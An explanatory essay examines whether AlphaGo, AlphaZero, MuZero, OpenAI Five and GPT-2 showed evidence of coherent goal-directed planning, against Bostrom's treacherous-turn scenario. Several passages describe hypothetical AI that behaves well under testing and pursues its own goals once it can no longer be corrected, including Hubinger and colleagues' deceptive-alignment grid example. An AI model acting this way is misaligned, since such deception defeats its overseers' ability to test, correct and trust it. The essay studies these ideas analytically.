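# What Game-Playing AI and GPT-2 Showed About Whether AI Would Be a Coherent Agent

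## What was the dispute about, and which systems were used as evidence?

The treacherous turn is a scenario from the literature on AI risk in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, then acts on different goals once people can no longer stop it. Whether this could happen depends partly on what kind of machine advanced AI turns out to be, and between 2016 and 2019 people looked for clues in a few impressive new systems. AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. OpenAI Five, from the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote fluent passages of text.

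The scenario assumes a coherent agent, meaning a system whose choices fit the pursuit of one stable set of goals across situations and over time. It also assumes a planner, a system that considers sequences of future actions and picks among them by their expected results. Some people thought planners were emerging in the new systems. Others saw bundles of heuristics, meaning many learned responses to particular situations, not directed by any single goal or plan. OpenAI (2018) took its early Dota 2 results as a sign that learning by trial and error can yield "long-term planning", which its own researchers had not expected. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos was more doubtful. He said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that he was not sure the ideas in AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, would generalize readily, because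 games are so unusual. Whether such programs are useful outside games is a separate question from whether they plan.

### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a story. AI spreads through cars, factories and armies. Investigators trace accidents to the machines' poor judgment, and smarter machines have fewer accidents. People conclude, on good evidence, that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a general machine intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. It behaves better as it grows more intelligent, so the group lets it out. Bostrom argues that the trend can reverse: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." An AI with unfriendly goals has reason to cooperate only while people can still shut it down.

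In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher explains the role of the treacherous turn in Bostrom's larger argument. Bostrom claims that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that most final goals give a system reason to gather resources people depend on. A critic can reply that developers should test the AI before releasing it. Bostrom answers with the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. Danaher compares this answer to the view of some theists that suffering which looks pointless may serve a purpose beyond human understanding. Bostrom and these theists both deny that we can infer how things are from how they seem,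 and Danaher reasonably worries that this denial could be used to dismiss all reassuring evidence. If good behavior under test cannot settle the matter, the obvious next step is to look inside the machine and ask whether training produces the sort of system that could carry out such a strategy.

To carry it out, the AI needs a goal that stays the same from when it is weak to when it is strong. It has to compare acting now with waiting, which means predicting how people will react to each. It also needs some understanding of its own situation, including that people are testing it and could alter it. A system without these can still do harm through error or a badly chosen objective, but it cannot plan to wait until it is strong.

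Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, and two of his variations change these requirements. In one, the AI does not care about its own survival. It malfunctions in a reassuring way so that the engineers draw a false lesson and put more trust in a successor with similar goals. This takes more foresight than the basic story, because the AI must plan for what happens after its own end. In the other, an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy does so for years by being helpful, without scheming, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job better. If it is already too powerful to stop by then, it never needs to deceive anyone, though it must still have kept one goal throughout and looked for better ways to achieve it. If it is not yet that powerful, it has to hide the idea and wait, so all the original requirements apply.

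### How such systems learn

In a small maze with a door, a character can step up, down, left or right. At each step, a program receives what the character can see and returns a direction. That program is the **policy**. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines the policy for OpenAI Five as a function from the history of observations to a probability for each possible action. At one junction in the maze, the policy might give 70% to left, 20% to up, and 5% each to down and right. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

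The **reward** is a number that the designers attach to events. In the maze, the character gets 1 for reaching a door and 0 for everything else. An **episode** is one run from the starting square to the door or the time limit, after which everything resets. Reinforcement learning runs many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that tended to come before reward become more likely. When a reward is rare, an untrained network may almost never reach it, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, such as a fraction of a point for entering a new corridor. OpenAI did this for Dota 2, where the policy earned reward for collecting resources and killing opponents as well as for winning.

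In **model-free learning**, the designers give the policy no simulator or search procedure to use when it acts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with model-based learning, in which a system has or acquires a model of its environment and plans with it. At a junction in a maze, a model-free character's network returns "left", while a model-based character can try "left, then up" in its model before moving, find a dead end, and go right. The term "model-free" describes what the designers built, so a large network trained this way might still develop something like a model of its own.

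In **self-play**, a system learns by competing against copies of itself. As the system improves, so do its opponents, so the difficulty rises with its skill and nobody has to supply a teacher. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat earlier strategies.

**Text prediction** is a different kind of training. For example, a network could be trained on thousands of written accounts of people walking through mazes ("left, left, up, door") to predict each next word. It would be scored only on its predictions, not on reaching a door. Given the opening of an account, it might still continue with a usable route, because the accounts contain routes. They also contain people getting lost, so a good predictor would sometimes continue that way too. GPT-2 was trained this way on a large collection of web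 pages.

### What training rewards and what the system aims at

The **training objective** is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase, such as doors reached, games won or words guessed correctly. A **learned goal** is whatever the trained system aims at, if it aims at anything. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute depends on keeping them separate.

Ants and bees maintain elaborate societies because evolution gave them instincts that together produce that result. No single ant needs to represent the colony's survival, let alone want it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". If this also applies to game-playing AI, a network could win at Dota 2 without anything inside it that represents winning.

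Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer more formally in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Because the definition concerns internal structure, success alone doesn't show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does no searching; the person who designed it did. They call a neural network that runs such a search a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet people pursue many other things, and some decide not to have children.

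Their maze example shows how a mismatch could go unnoticed. If every door in training happens to be red, a character that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will earn the same reward, however long they train in those mazes. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, they may head in different directions.

A system with the wrong goal will not necessarily make a treacherous turn. Hubinger and colleagues call the dangerous case deceptive alignment, in which a system serves the training objective only as a means to some other end. They illustrate it with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training pushes the agent toward corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible. Training corrects the agent after each of the first two episodes if it did not go to A, and then corrections stop. An agent that heads for B straight away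 gets there once, is corrected, and goes to A from then on. An agent that goes to A twice and then to B three times achieves its own goal better, because it reaches B three times instead of once.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, this works only if the agent has a goal that extends past the updates training makes to it, has some model of the objective that training is selecting for, and expects the threat of correction to end. An agent that cares only about the current episode would go to B at the first opportunity, where its designers could see it and correct it. Evidence about how far ahead a trained system's goals extend therefore bears directly on Bostrom's argument. Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to know when training would produce such long-term goals, but they thought it most plausible where the task itself rewards planning from one episode to the next.

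### Two pictures of a trained network

In the maze, a bundle of heuristics might consist of responses such as "at a fork with a long corridor on the left, go left", "step away from walls" and "when something red is close, walk to it". A planner would represent the layout and the door, work out where different routes lead, and take one that reaches the door.

A planner and a collection of heuristics may behave identically in familiar mazes, because a large enough set of heuristics, tuned over millions of episodes, works very well. Victories alone were therefore weak evidence for either side. Unfamiliar mazes are more informative. If someone blocks the usual corridor, a character relying on heuristics should fail in strange, local ways, such as walking into the new wall, circling, or carrying out a good maneuver where it makes no sense. A planner should take a sensible detour, possibly one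 that never occurred in training, though the detour will lead to the wrong place if the planner has learned the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds on that last distinction. It separates cases where an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation from cases where it keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, such as avoiding obstacles competently while heading to the wrong place. The second kind looks like planning, but a couple of robust habits (avoid obstacles, keep heading right) could also produce it. Telling planning from habit would require changing the situation in several ways or looking inside the network.

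Why would training produce one kind of system rather than the other? Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. Let P be the total amount of selection that training can perform, in bits, where one bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. Let N be the number of distinct situations the system will face, each of which needs its own policy. The trained system can do some selecting itself when it meets a situation; call that amount x, and let f(x) be what it costs training to build the ability. Whatever training has left over goes into tuning ready-made responses, spread across all N situations. Each situation then gets a total of

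(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model says that training will favor the value of x that makes this largest. An additional bit of x is worth having as long as it costs training fewer than N bits to build.

Suppose a system needs 20 extra bits to work out its own route through a maze. In a world of five mazes, those bits could instead provide four bits of tuned responses for each maze, so tuning is much better. In a world of a thousand mazes, they would provide only a fiftieth of a bit for each, so search is better. The advantage of search grows as the world becomes more varied.

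The authors call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. An important one is that situations are completely distinct, which is rarely true in practice. A response learned in one maze often helps in the next, so heuristics can work better than the formula implies. The authors expected that many systems of the time, which used far more computation in training than in operation, would be "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They saw chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as tasks where heuristics alone were not enough, since the best programs there relied on a search procedure that people had written by hand.

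A system can also combine planning with heuristics. Schrittwieser and colleagues' program MuZero has a policy network that suggests actions and a search that tries them out in a learned model, and the amount of search is adjustable. On Atari video games it played well even with a single simulated step, which amounts to following the network's first suggestion. More search helped slightly, up to about 100 simulations per move, and then stopped helping, perhaps because the learned model of those games was not accurate enough. In Go its strength kept rising with searches up to about a hundred times longer than those used in training. So how much a program relies on planning can vary from task to task, and there may be no single answer to whether it is a planner or a collection of heuristics.

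### The systems

The table covers the systems people cited most, and MuZero, which came at the end of the period and had features of several of the others. Tree search is a hand-written procedure that explores possible moves and replies before the program chooses a move.

| System | Date | Training signal | Built-in search? | Length of an episode | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (DeepMind) | 2016 | Moves from human games, then wins and losses in self-play | Yes, tree search using the rules of Go | About 150 moves | Beat Lee Sedol |
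| AlphaZero (DeepMind) | December 2017 | Self-play only: win +1, draw 0, loss −1 | Yes, tree search using the rules of each game | About 80 moves in chess, 150 in Go | Beat leading programs at chess, shogi and Go |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | June 2018; champions' match April 2019 | Self-play, with rewards for winning and for intermediate gains | No | About 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps | Beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 |
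| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | January 2019 | Imitation of human games, then results against other versions of itself | No | Up to an hour, with tens of thousands of moves | Beat two StarCraft II professionals 5–0 each |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Predicting the next piece of text | No | None in the sense of a game | Continued a short prompt with paragraphs of fluent text |
| MuZero (DeepMind) | November 2019 | Game results and scores, plus predictions of its own search results | Yes, tree search inside a learned model | Board games as above; Atari games up to 30 minutes | Matched AlphaZero without knowing the rules; set a new record across 57 Atari games |

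AlphaGo and AlphaZero differ mainly in what they started from. AlphaGo learned from millions of positions in human games because, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist had managed to write down successful rules of thumb for Go. An intermediate version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero used the same method for three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in chess, while Stockfish, the conventional program it played, examined 70 million.

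Some of the headline results need qualifying. OpenAI Five played with 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written scripts made some of its decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. When OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but that figure includes as wins the 3,140 games the humans abandoned. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes matches played on one map, with both sides using the same one of the game's three factions. The system could also see everything visible to its units across the whole map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera. One of the two professionals later beat a prototype that also had to move the camera, but that prototype had trained for only seven days.

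The lengths in the table are not directly comparable either. A move in Go is a deliberate choice that can decide the game, while most of OpenAI Five's 20,000 steps had very little effect individually. A long match also need not mean that the player looked far ahead, and training usually gives later rewards less weight, by an amount the designers choose. GPT-2 does not fit the columns because it had no opponent and nothing to win. People brought it into the dispute because its abilities seemed to have come without the training expected to produce an agent.

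## Did AlphaGo behave like an agent pursuing a goal?

Of the systems in the table, AlphaGo looked most like a planner, because its programmers had built it to look ahead. Its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 led Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, to use it as a small-scale illustration of how a much smarter, goal-directed machine would appear to the people facing it. How good the illustration is depends partly on how AlphaGo chose its moves.

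### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more than half of the board wins. A position has about 250 legal moves, so no program can check every continuation of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a search that uses two kinds of neural network to reduce the number of continuations it has to check.

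The policy network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. On new positions, its top choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. They then made a copy and improved it through self-play, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero before the game ended. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

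The value network takes a position and estimates the game's result as a number between −1 and 1. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network had played against itself. The number estimates who will win if both sides go on playing as the policy network does, so it would be a poor guide if that policy were weak. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a textbook that also covers AlphaGo, warns against reading it simply as a prediction of who will win.

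AlphaGo's search uses both networks to explore a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. In each simulation, the program starts at the current position and picks moves for both sides until it reaches the edge of the tree. The value network then evaluates that position, and a much faster, cruder policy plays the game out to the end, which gives +1 or −1. The program averages these two numbers and uses the result to update its record of every move on the path. Once a position at the edge has had more than 40 visits, it joins the tree, and the policy network supplies a starting probability for each move from there.

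At every position inside the tree, the program picks the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, P(a) is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and N is the number of simulations through all the moves in that position. The constant c, which Silver and colleagues set to 5, controls how much the program explores. The part after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the policy network gave a high probability and the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as more simulations go through the move.

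Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three plausible moves, so that √N is 10.

| Move | P | Visits n | Average result Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Move C has the worst average and the lowest probability, but the search has rarely tried it, so its bonus is 5 × 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.83 and the next simulation goes there. If the value network rates the resulting position as even (0) and the fast playout ends in a loss (−1), their average of −0.5 lowers C's average result from 0.10 to 0. C's total drops to about 0.72, and the following simulation goes to B.

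When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few outliers can distort an average more easily than a visit count. If time ran out now, it would play A, although B has the better average. But the version that played matches kept searching when the most visited move and the move with the best average differed. In this example, most of the extra simulations would go to B as long as its average held up.

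AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate human players than with a stronger version trained further through self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was probably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had pushed the stronger version toward a single best one.

### Yudkowsky's reading of the match

Yudkowsky (2016) wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* after AlphaGo won the second game and posted it while the program was winning the third. Professional commentators had judged long stretches of the first two games to be even or better for Lee, but AlphaGo won both. Yudkowsky suspected that the commentators had misread the board. AlphaGo played to maximize its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it had no reason to build the visible lead in territory that people expect from a strong player.

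Alex Irpan (2016) made this point more exactly in a blog post two days after the match. A common explanation on Go forums was that AlphaGo prefers a move that wins by one point 90% of the time to a move that wins by ten points 80% of the time. Irpan objected that the program compares only the probabilities, 90% and 80%, and never the points. A big lead matters only insofar as it makes losing less likely. This fits the published design, in which the reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the final score.

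Yudkowsky drew a general lesson from this. People had assumed that trying to win at Go involves getting ahead on territory early, because human players who try to win usually do. Strong optimization for winning dropped everything that didn't contribute to winning, including features that people had thought were part of the goal.

Early chess programs had habits, such as moving the queen too often, that helped people guess what they would do next. As the programs improved, knowing such habits stopped being useful. Yudkowsky proposed that a human facing a modern chess program should instead predict its moves as if a time machine had checked the future and returned a move that leads to a win. It follows that if an expert thinks the best move is X and the machine plays Y, the expert should conclude that X was not the best move. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo illustrated this way of predicting moves,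 since the purpose of some of its moves became clear only much later in the game. He recommended the same approach to a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People should predict its behavior by asking which action leads to the most paperclips, without imagining that it has a personality.

This claim is about predicting AlphaGo from outside, and Yudkowsky noted that an ordinary computation produced each move. Like success in familiar mazes, it fits both a planner and a large enough set of heuristics. The rule is useful to anyone playing against AlphaGo, but it gives little help in deciding what kind of system AlphaGo is.

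The essay comes closest to the treacherous turn when it discusses timing. AlphaGo did not appear dangerous until it won at the end, and Yudkowsky took this as an accidental illustration that someone facing a smarter opponent may not learn that anything is wrong until it is too late. But he attributed the effect to the structure of Go and to how human professionals play stronger opponents, holding on to territory they understand while giving away chances of winning that they do not. The published program learned by playing itself and looked ahead as if its opponent were another AlphaGo, so he wrote that it "probably has no model of humans" and was probably not hiding its strength on purpose.

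The design supports him, although AlphaGo did have a statistical picture of which moves strong people tend to play. Its policy network had learned this from human games, and its search used it for both sides. But nothing in AlphaGo represented what Lee believed about the position, and its calculations gave no credit for a position that looked better to Lee than it was. AlphaGo could also only place stones, pass or resign, so deceiving its makers was not an option.

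The evidence that AlphaGo had a hidden lead was mixed. A spectator in the online discussion *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* recalled that Michael Redmond, the American professional who commentated in English, had clearly thought Lee was winning the first game. An account of the match quoted in the same discussion has Redmond calling a game "very close" while Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who could see the program's own estimate, shook his head, as Yudkowsky's hypothesis predicts. But according to slides from the University of Alberta (2016), which had long researched computer Go, AlphaGo made a mistake in the lower left in the first game, fell behind, and then came back. If so, the commentators had read the board correctly. Yudkowsky expected the question to remain open for some years, until several stronger programs could analyze the games.

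### Game 4

Lee won the fourth game on 13 March. AlphaGo, playing black, had a strong position through the first half. With move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the center of the board. The American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reported that Redmond called the move "really brilliant". AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, began a run of bad moves at move 87, and resigned after move 180.

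Hassabis gave DeepMind's explanation on Twitter during the game. According to the radio station WFDD's report *After three losses, master Go player scores win against computer*, he wrote that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79 but thought it was doing well until move 87. He added that by "thought" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. So AlphaGo's estimate of its chances stayed too high for four turns after its mistake.

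Google later reported that, by DeepMind's data, Lee's move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game, which commentators had admired as something hardly any human would try, had the same chance. If these figures came from the policy network, the selection formula suggests how AlphaGo could find move 37 and miss move 78. The exploration bonus is proportional to the network's probability, so a move at 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus 3,000 times smaller than a move at 30% with the same number of visits. The search will return to such an unlikely move only if its first few results look good. They evidently did for move 37, so AlphaGo played it despite the low probability that a human would. Move 78 was an opponent's reply inside the tree, and if the value network misjudged the resulting position, the search would have had little reason to return to it. This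 is a reconstruction from the published design, but it is consistent with Hassabis's account.

The bad moves after move 87 look different from the original mistake, because by then AlphaGo's estimate of its chances was low and roughly right. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, considered them typical of programs that use this type of search. Part of the reason may be that AlphaGo treated a loss by one point the same as a loss by thirty. A human who falls behind usually tries to keep the game close and wait for an error, but once every sensible continuation seemed to lose, AlphaGo had no reason to prefer solid moves. Moves that work only if the opponent blunders could then score higher, especially since the fast playouts, in which a crude policy plays both sides, contain many blunders.

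After the loss, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for the fault, IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts. An interviewer for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM later recalled that Silver called the problem "delusions", meaning persistent holes in the program's evaluation of a play. A similar but better-trained program may not share this hole. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review of the game by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo, a later engine, keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation. AI Sensei sells analysis by that engine, so it isn't a neutral judge, and Go programs turned out to have other holes. In 2023, a strong amateur beat a top program in 14 of 15 games, as Marcus reports in *David beats Go-liath*.

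Yudkowsky revised his essay after the loss. He added a note at the top saying that the way AlphaGo lost had at least partially invalidated it, and a passage near the end calling the program "superhuman with bugs". Some of its strange moves were too clever for people to follow, and a few were just bad. He also accepted that close games might come from a quirk of the search algorithm rather than from a lead that humans could not see. This matters because he had argued that such habits stop being useful for prediction once a program is strong enough. He still applied the argument to chess, where programs had played far above human level for years without such failures.

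His corollary about experts held up worst. Commentators who called move 79 a mistake were right, but under the rule they should have assumed they were wrong. In the fifth game, AlphaGo played an early move that looked like an error, though Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, thought it might have been inventive and strong. AlphaGo won, but the result did not settle whether the move was an error. The rule works only for a machine already known to be nearly free of exploitable errors, and a few wins against a champion do not establish that.

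### The programmers wrote the planner

Training accounted for only part of AlphaGo's apparent pursuit of a goal. AlphaGo was a planner because people had written a planning procedure. The programmers supplied the rules of Go, which let the search work out the position after any sequence of moves. They wrote the search itself, including the selection formula and the instruction to play the most visited move. They also defined winning, which was used as the reward in self-play and to score finished playouts. Training supplied the policy and value networks, which suggest moves and judge positions.

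This limits what we can learn from the match about a treacherous turn. Bostrom's scenario requires training to produce a system that plans toward a goal of its own. AlphaGo is good evidence that if a machine plans well toward a fixed goal, its behavior may look strange, it may give up things that people assumed were part of the goal, and its advantage may not show until late. Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about this conditional claim, and game 4 weakens the claim only where the machine misjudges its situation. The match is not evidence that training without a built-in search would produce such a machine.

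AlphaGo did not always maximize its chance of winning. The published version resigned when it estimated that chance at less than 10%. A player trying only to win would never resign, because resigning reduces a small chance to zero. AlphaGo's programmers added this rule separately, and it overrode the search.

AlphaGo's programmers wanted it to win under the rules of Go, but its search mostly pursued a high score from the value network, balanced by the playouts. These two goals usually agree, but at move 79 of the fourth game they diverged, and AlphaGo kept choosing moves based on a wrong estimate. This resembles a mild form of the gap that Hubinger and colleagues describe between a training objective and a learned goal. The value network's error was a misjudgment of the position that more training data could correct, not a stable preference for something other than winning.

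AlphaGo kept the same aim throughout each game and reused the relevant part of its search tree from one move to the next. Its search planned only to the end of the current game, and nothing in its design gave it a goal concerning the next game or whether DeepMind later changed its networks.

### The network without the search

A reader could accept all this and still object that it overstates the role of search. If most of AlphaGo's strength came from its networks, training might have produced something like planning, with the search only refining its play. Results from before the match gave this objection some support. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network only to predict the moves of strong human players, then had it play without search. It beat GnuGo, a traditional program, in 97% of games and matched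 a program that simulated two million positions per move.

The 2016 version of AlphaGo did not support the objection. Silver and colleagues rated programs on the Elo scale, where a 230-point gap means the stronger player should win about 79% of the time. AlphaGo on a single machine was rated 2,890. Its policy network alone was rated 1,517, several hundred points below the best commercial Go programs of the time. Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908. A larger version of AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in October 2015.

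AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games, changed the picture. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated its network on its own, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability and looking ahead at nothing. The ratings in their tournament were:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |
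| AlphaGo, the version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The two papers' rating scales seem comparable, since both gave the version that beat Fan Hui almost the same rating (3,140 in the 2016 paper). If so, the bare network was about 150 points stronger than Fan Hui and should beat him in roughly 70% of games, which is professional level without any search. The rating comes from games against other programs, which can overstate a program's strength against people, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general level.

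The search still made the program much stronger. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 rating points means the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though ratings are not reliable across gaps that large.

The network became so strong by learning from search, which complicates the question further. In every position of its self-play games, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations, and training then adjusted the network to favor the moves the search had favored and to predict the eventual winner. The better network made the next searches stronger, which gave the network better examples to learn from. Over 40 days and 29 million games, it learned to approximate in one step what the search had needed 1,600 simulations to find.

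The network's strength without search is compatible with both pictures of a trained system. It may have learned an internal procedure for working through moves and replies, or it may have learned a huge number of patterns that happen to match what look-ahead would recommend, much as an experienced player can see a good move at a glance. There is slight evidence for patterns in how AlphaGo Zero learned "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board but repeat the same simple step. Human beginners learn to read ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them surprisingly late in training, after many subtler ideas. A system that had learned to calculate step by step should find them easy, though this observation concerns the whole program and not only its network. Ratings alone can't be used to tell which picture is right. The question became answerable only when researchers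 looked inside such networks, and they later found signs of look-ahead in a chess network that plays without search.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from examples produced by a hand-written search. If the network did plan internally, that would show that training on such examples can teach a network to plan. It would be much weaker evidence about whether networks learn to plan without them.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and what remained hand-written

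In chess, AlphaZero showed a version of the behavior that had interested Yudkowsky. According to the Communications of the ACM interview, it often shocked chess players by giving up a lot of material for a long-term advantage. Chess players count material, as Go players count territory, because having more of it usually goes with winning. AlphaZero's reward, like AlphaGo's, depended only on the result of the game.

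AlphaZero's search still needed the rules to work out which moves are legal, what position each move leads to, and who has won when a game ends. MuZero, in November 2019, replaced the rules in its search with a learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network to take a position and a series of imagined moves and predict the rewards along the way, the moves that a search would favor, and the eventual result. The model can represent positions in any form as long as those predictions are accurate, so it does not have to reproduce the board. MuZero runs a tree search similar to AlphaZero's inside this model.

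| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which moves look promising | Learned, from human games | Learned, from its own searches | Learned, from its own searches |
| How good a position is | Learned, plus playouts to the end | Learned | Learned |
| What a move leads to | Programmers | Programmers | Learned |
| How to search and choose | Programmers | Programmers | Programmers |
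| What counts as success | Programmers | Programmers | Programmers |

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind's programs learned through training more and more of what programmers had once supplied. MuZero's model was a step toward Bostrom's scenario, because the program learned to predict the consequences of its moves without anyone programming them in. But people still designed the procedure that compared those consequences and the reward that made one better than another.

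## Did OpenAI Five plan ahead?

OpenAI Five did not use search while playing Dota 2, so if it planned during a game, it had learned to do so in training. That makes it a better test than AlphaGo of whether training can produce a planner. Many researchers had expected such long games to require new methods. One candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system chooses a large action, such as attacking a certain tower, and another part works out the individual moves. OpenAI Five chose only individual moves, and it still beat the world champions.

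There is good evidence that OpenAI Five's training took account of consequences several minutes away, but much weaker evidence that the network itself considered possible futures and chose among them.

### The network and the decisions people scripted

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and towers defend each lane. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Heroes collect gold and experience that make them stronger. Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

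The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game. Five copies of one network, all with the same parameters, controlled the five heroes. The copies received nearly the same information, plus an input that identified the hero each one controlled. The network was recurrent, so it had a memory, a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it carried from step to step and updated with each new observation. If a copy had settled on an attack but not yet begun it, any record of that decision would have to be in the hidden state.

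Besides buying items, the hand-written scripts chose which abilities each hero upgraded and which items it kept in reserve, and they controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes. Saving gold for an expensive item is one of the clearer ways to give up something now for a later benefit, but in OpenAI Five the scripts handled this with a fixed list for each hero. Berner and colleagues believed the network could eventually have made these decisions better, but they kept the scripts because the system was already beating the best human players.

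Another program picked the heroes before each match. With 17 heroes to choose from, there are 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. The program computed the network's estimated chance of winning for every pair, then chose the hero that left it best off against the opponent's strongest replies. It looked ahead in the way chess programs do, but people had written it, and it ran only before the game began.

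### How far ahead training looked

Under OpenAI's reward scheme, a win earned every hero on the team 5 points. Destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points, depending on the tower, and destroying a barracks, a building inside the enemy base, earned 6. A hero lost a point for dying and gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold. Because heroes become much more powerful during a game, the designers shrank every reward except the one for winning by 40% every ten minutes. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes was therefore worth about 1.3 points. The designers also subtracted the other team's average reward, and during training they moved from mostly individual rewards to full sharing among teammates.

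These intermediate rewards make the network's behavior harder to interpret. Destroying a tower earned points by itself, so training would favor it even in a network that represented nothing about winning. Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment that rewarded only the final result. The network learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written bot consistently, though nobody trained a champion this way.

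The discount factor, written γ, sets how much less a later reward counts. A reward that arrives n steps from now counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now. Berner and colleagues summarize this as a horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time that passes in one step. For the final OpenAI Five, T was 0.133 seconds and 1 − γ was 1/6300, so H was 0.133 × 6300, or about 840 seconds. That is 14 minutes. Rewards do not suddenly stop counting at the horizon. A reward 14 minutes away keeps about 37% of its weight, and the weight goes on shrinking from there.

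A 45-minute game has about 20,250 steps, and (1 − 1/6300)^20,250 is about 0.04, so at the start of the game, a reward at the end counted for about 4% of its full value. The table compares the final setting with two shorter horizons that OpenAI also used.

| Reward arrives after | Weight with a 3-minute horizon | Weight with a 6-minute horizon | Weight with a 14-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 72% | 85% | 93% |
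| 5 minutes | 19% | 43% | 70% |
| 14 minutes | 0.9% | 10% | 37% |
| 45 minutes | 0.00003% | 0.06% | 4% |
| 1 day | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |

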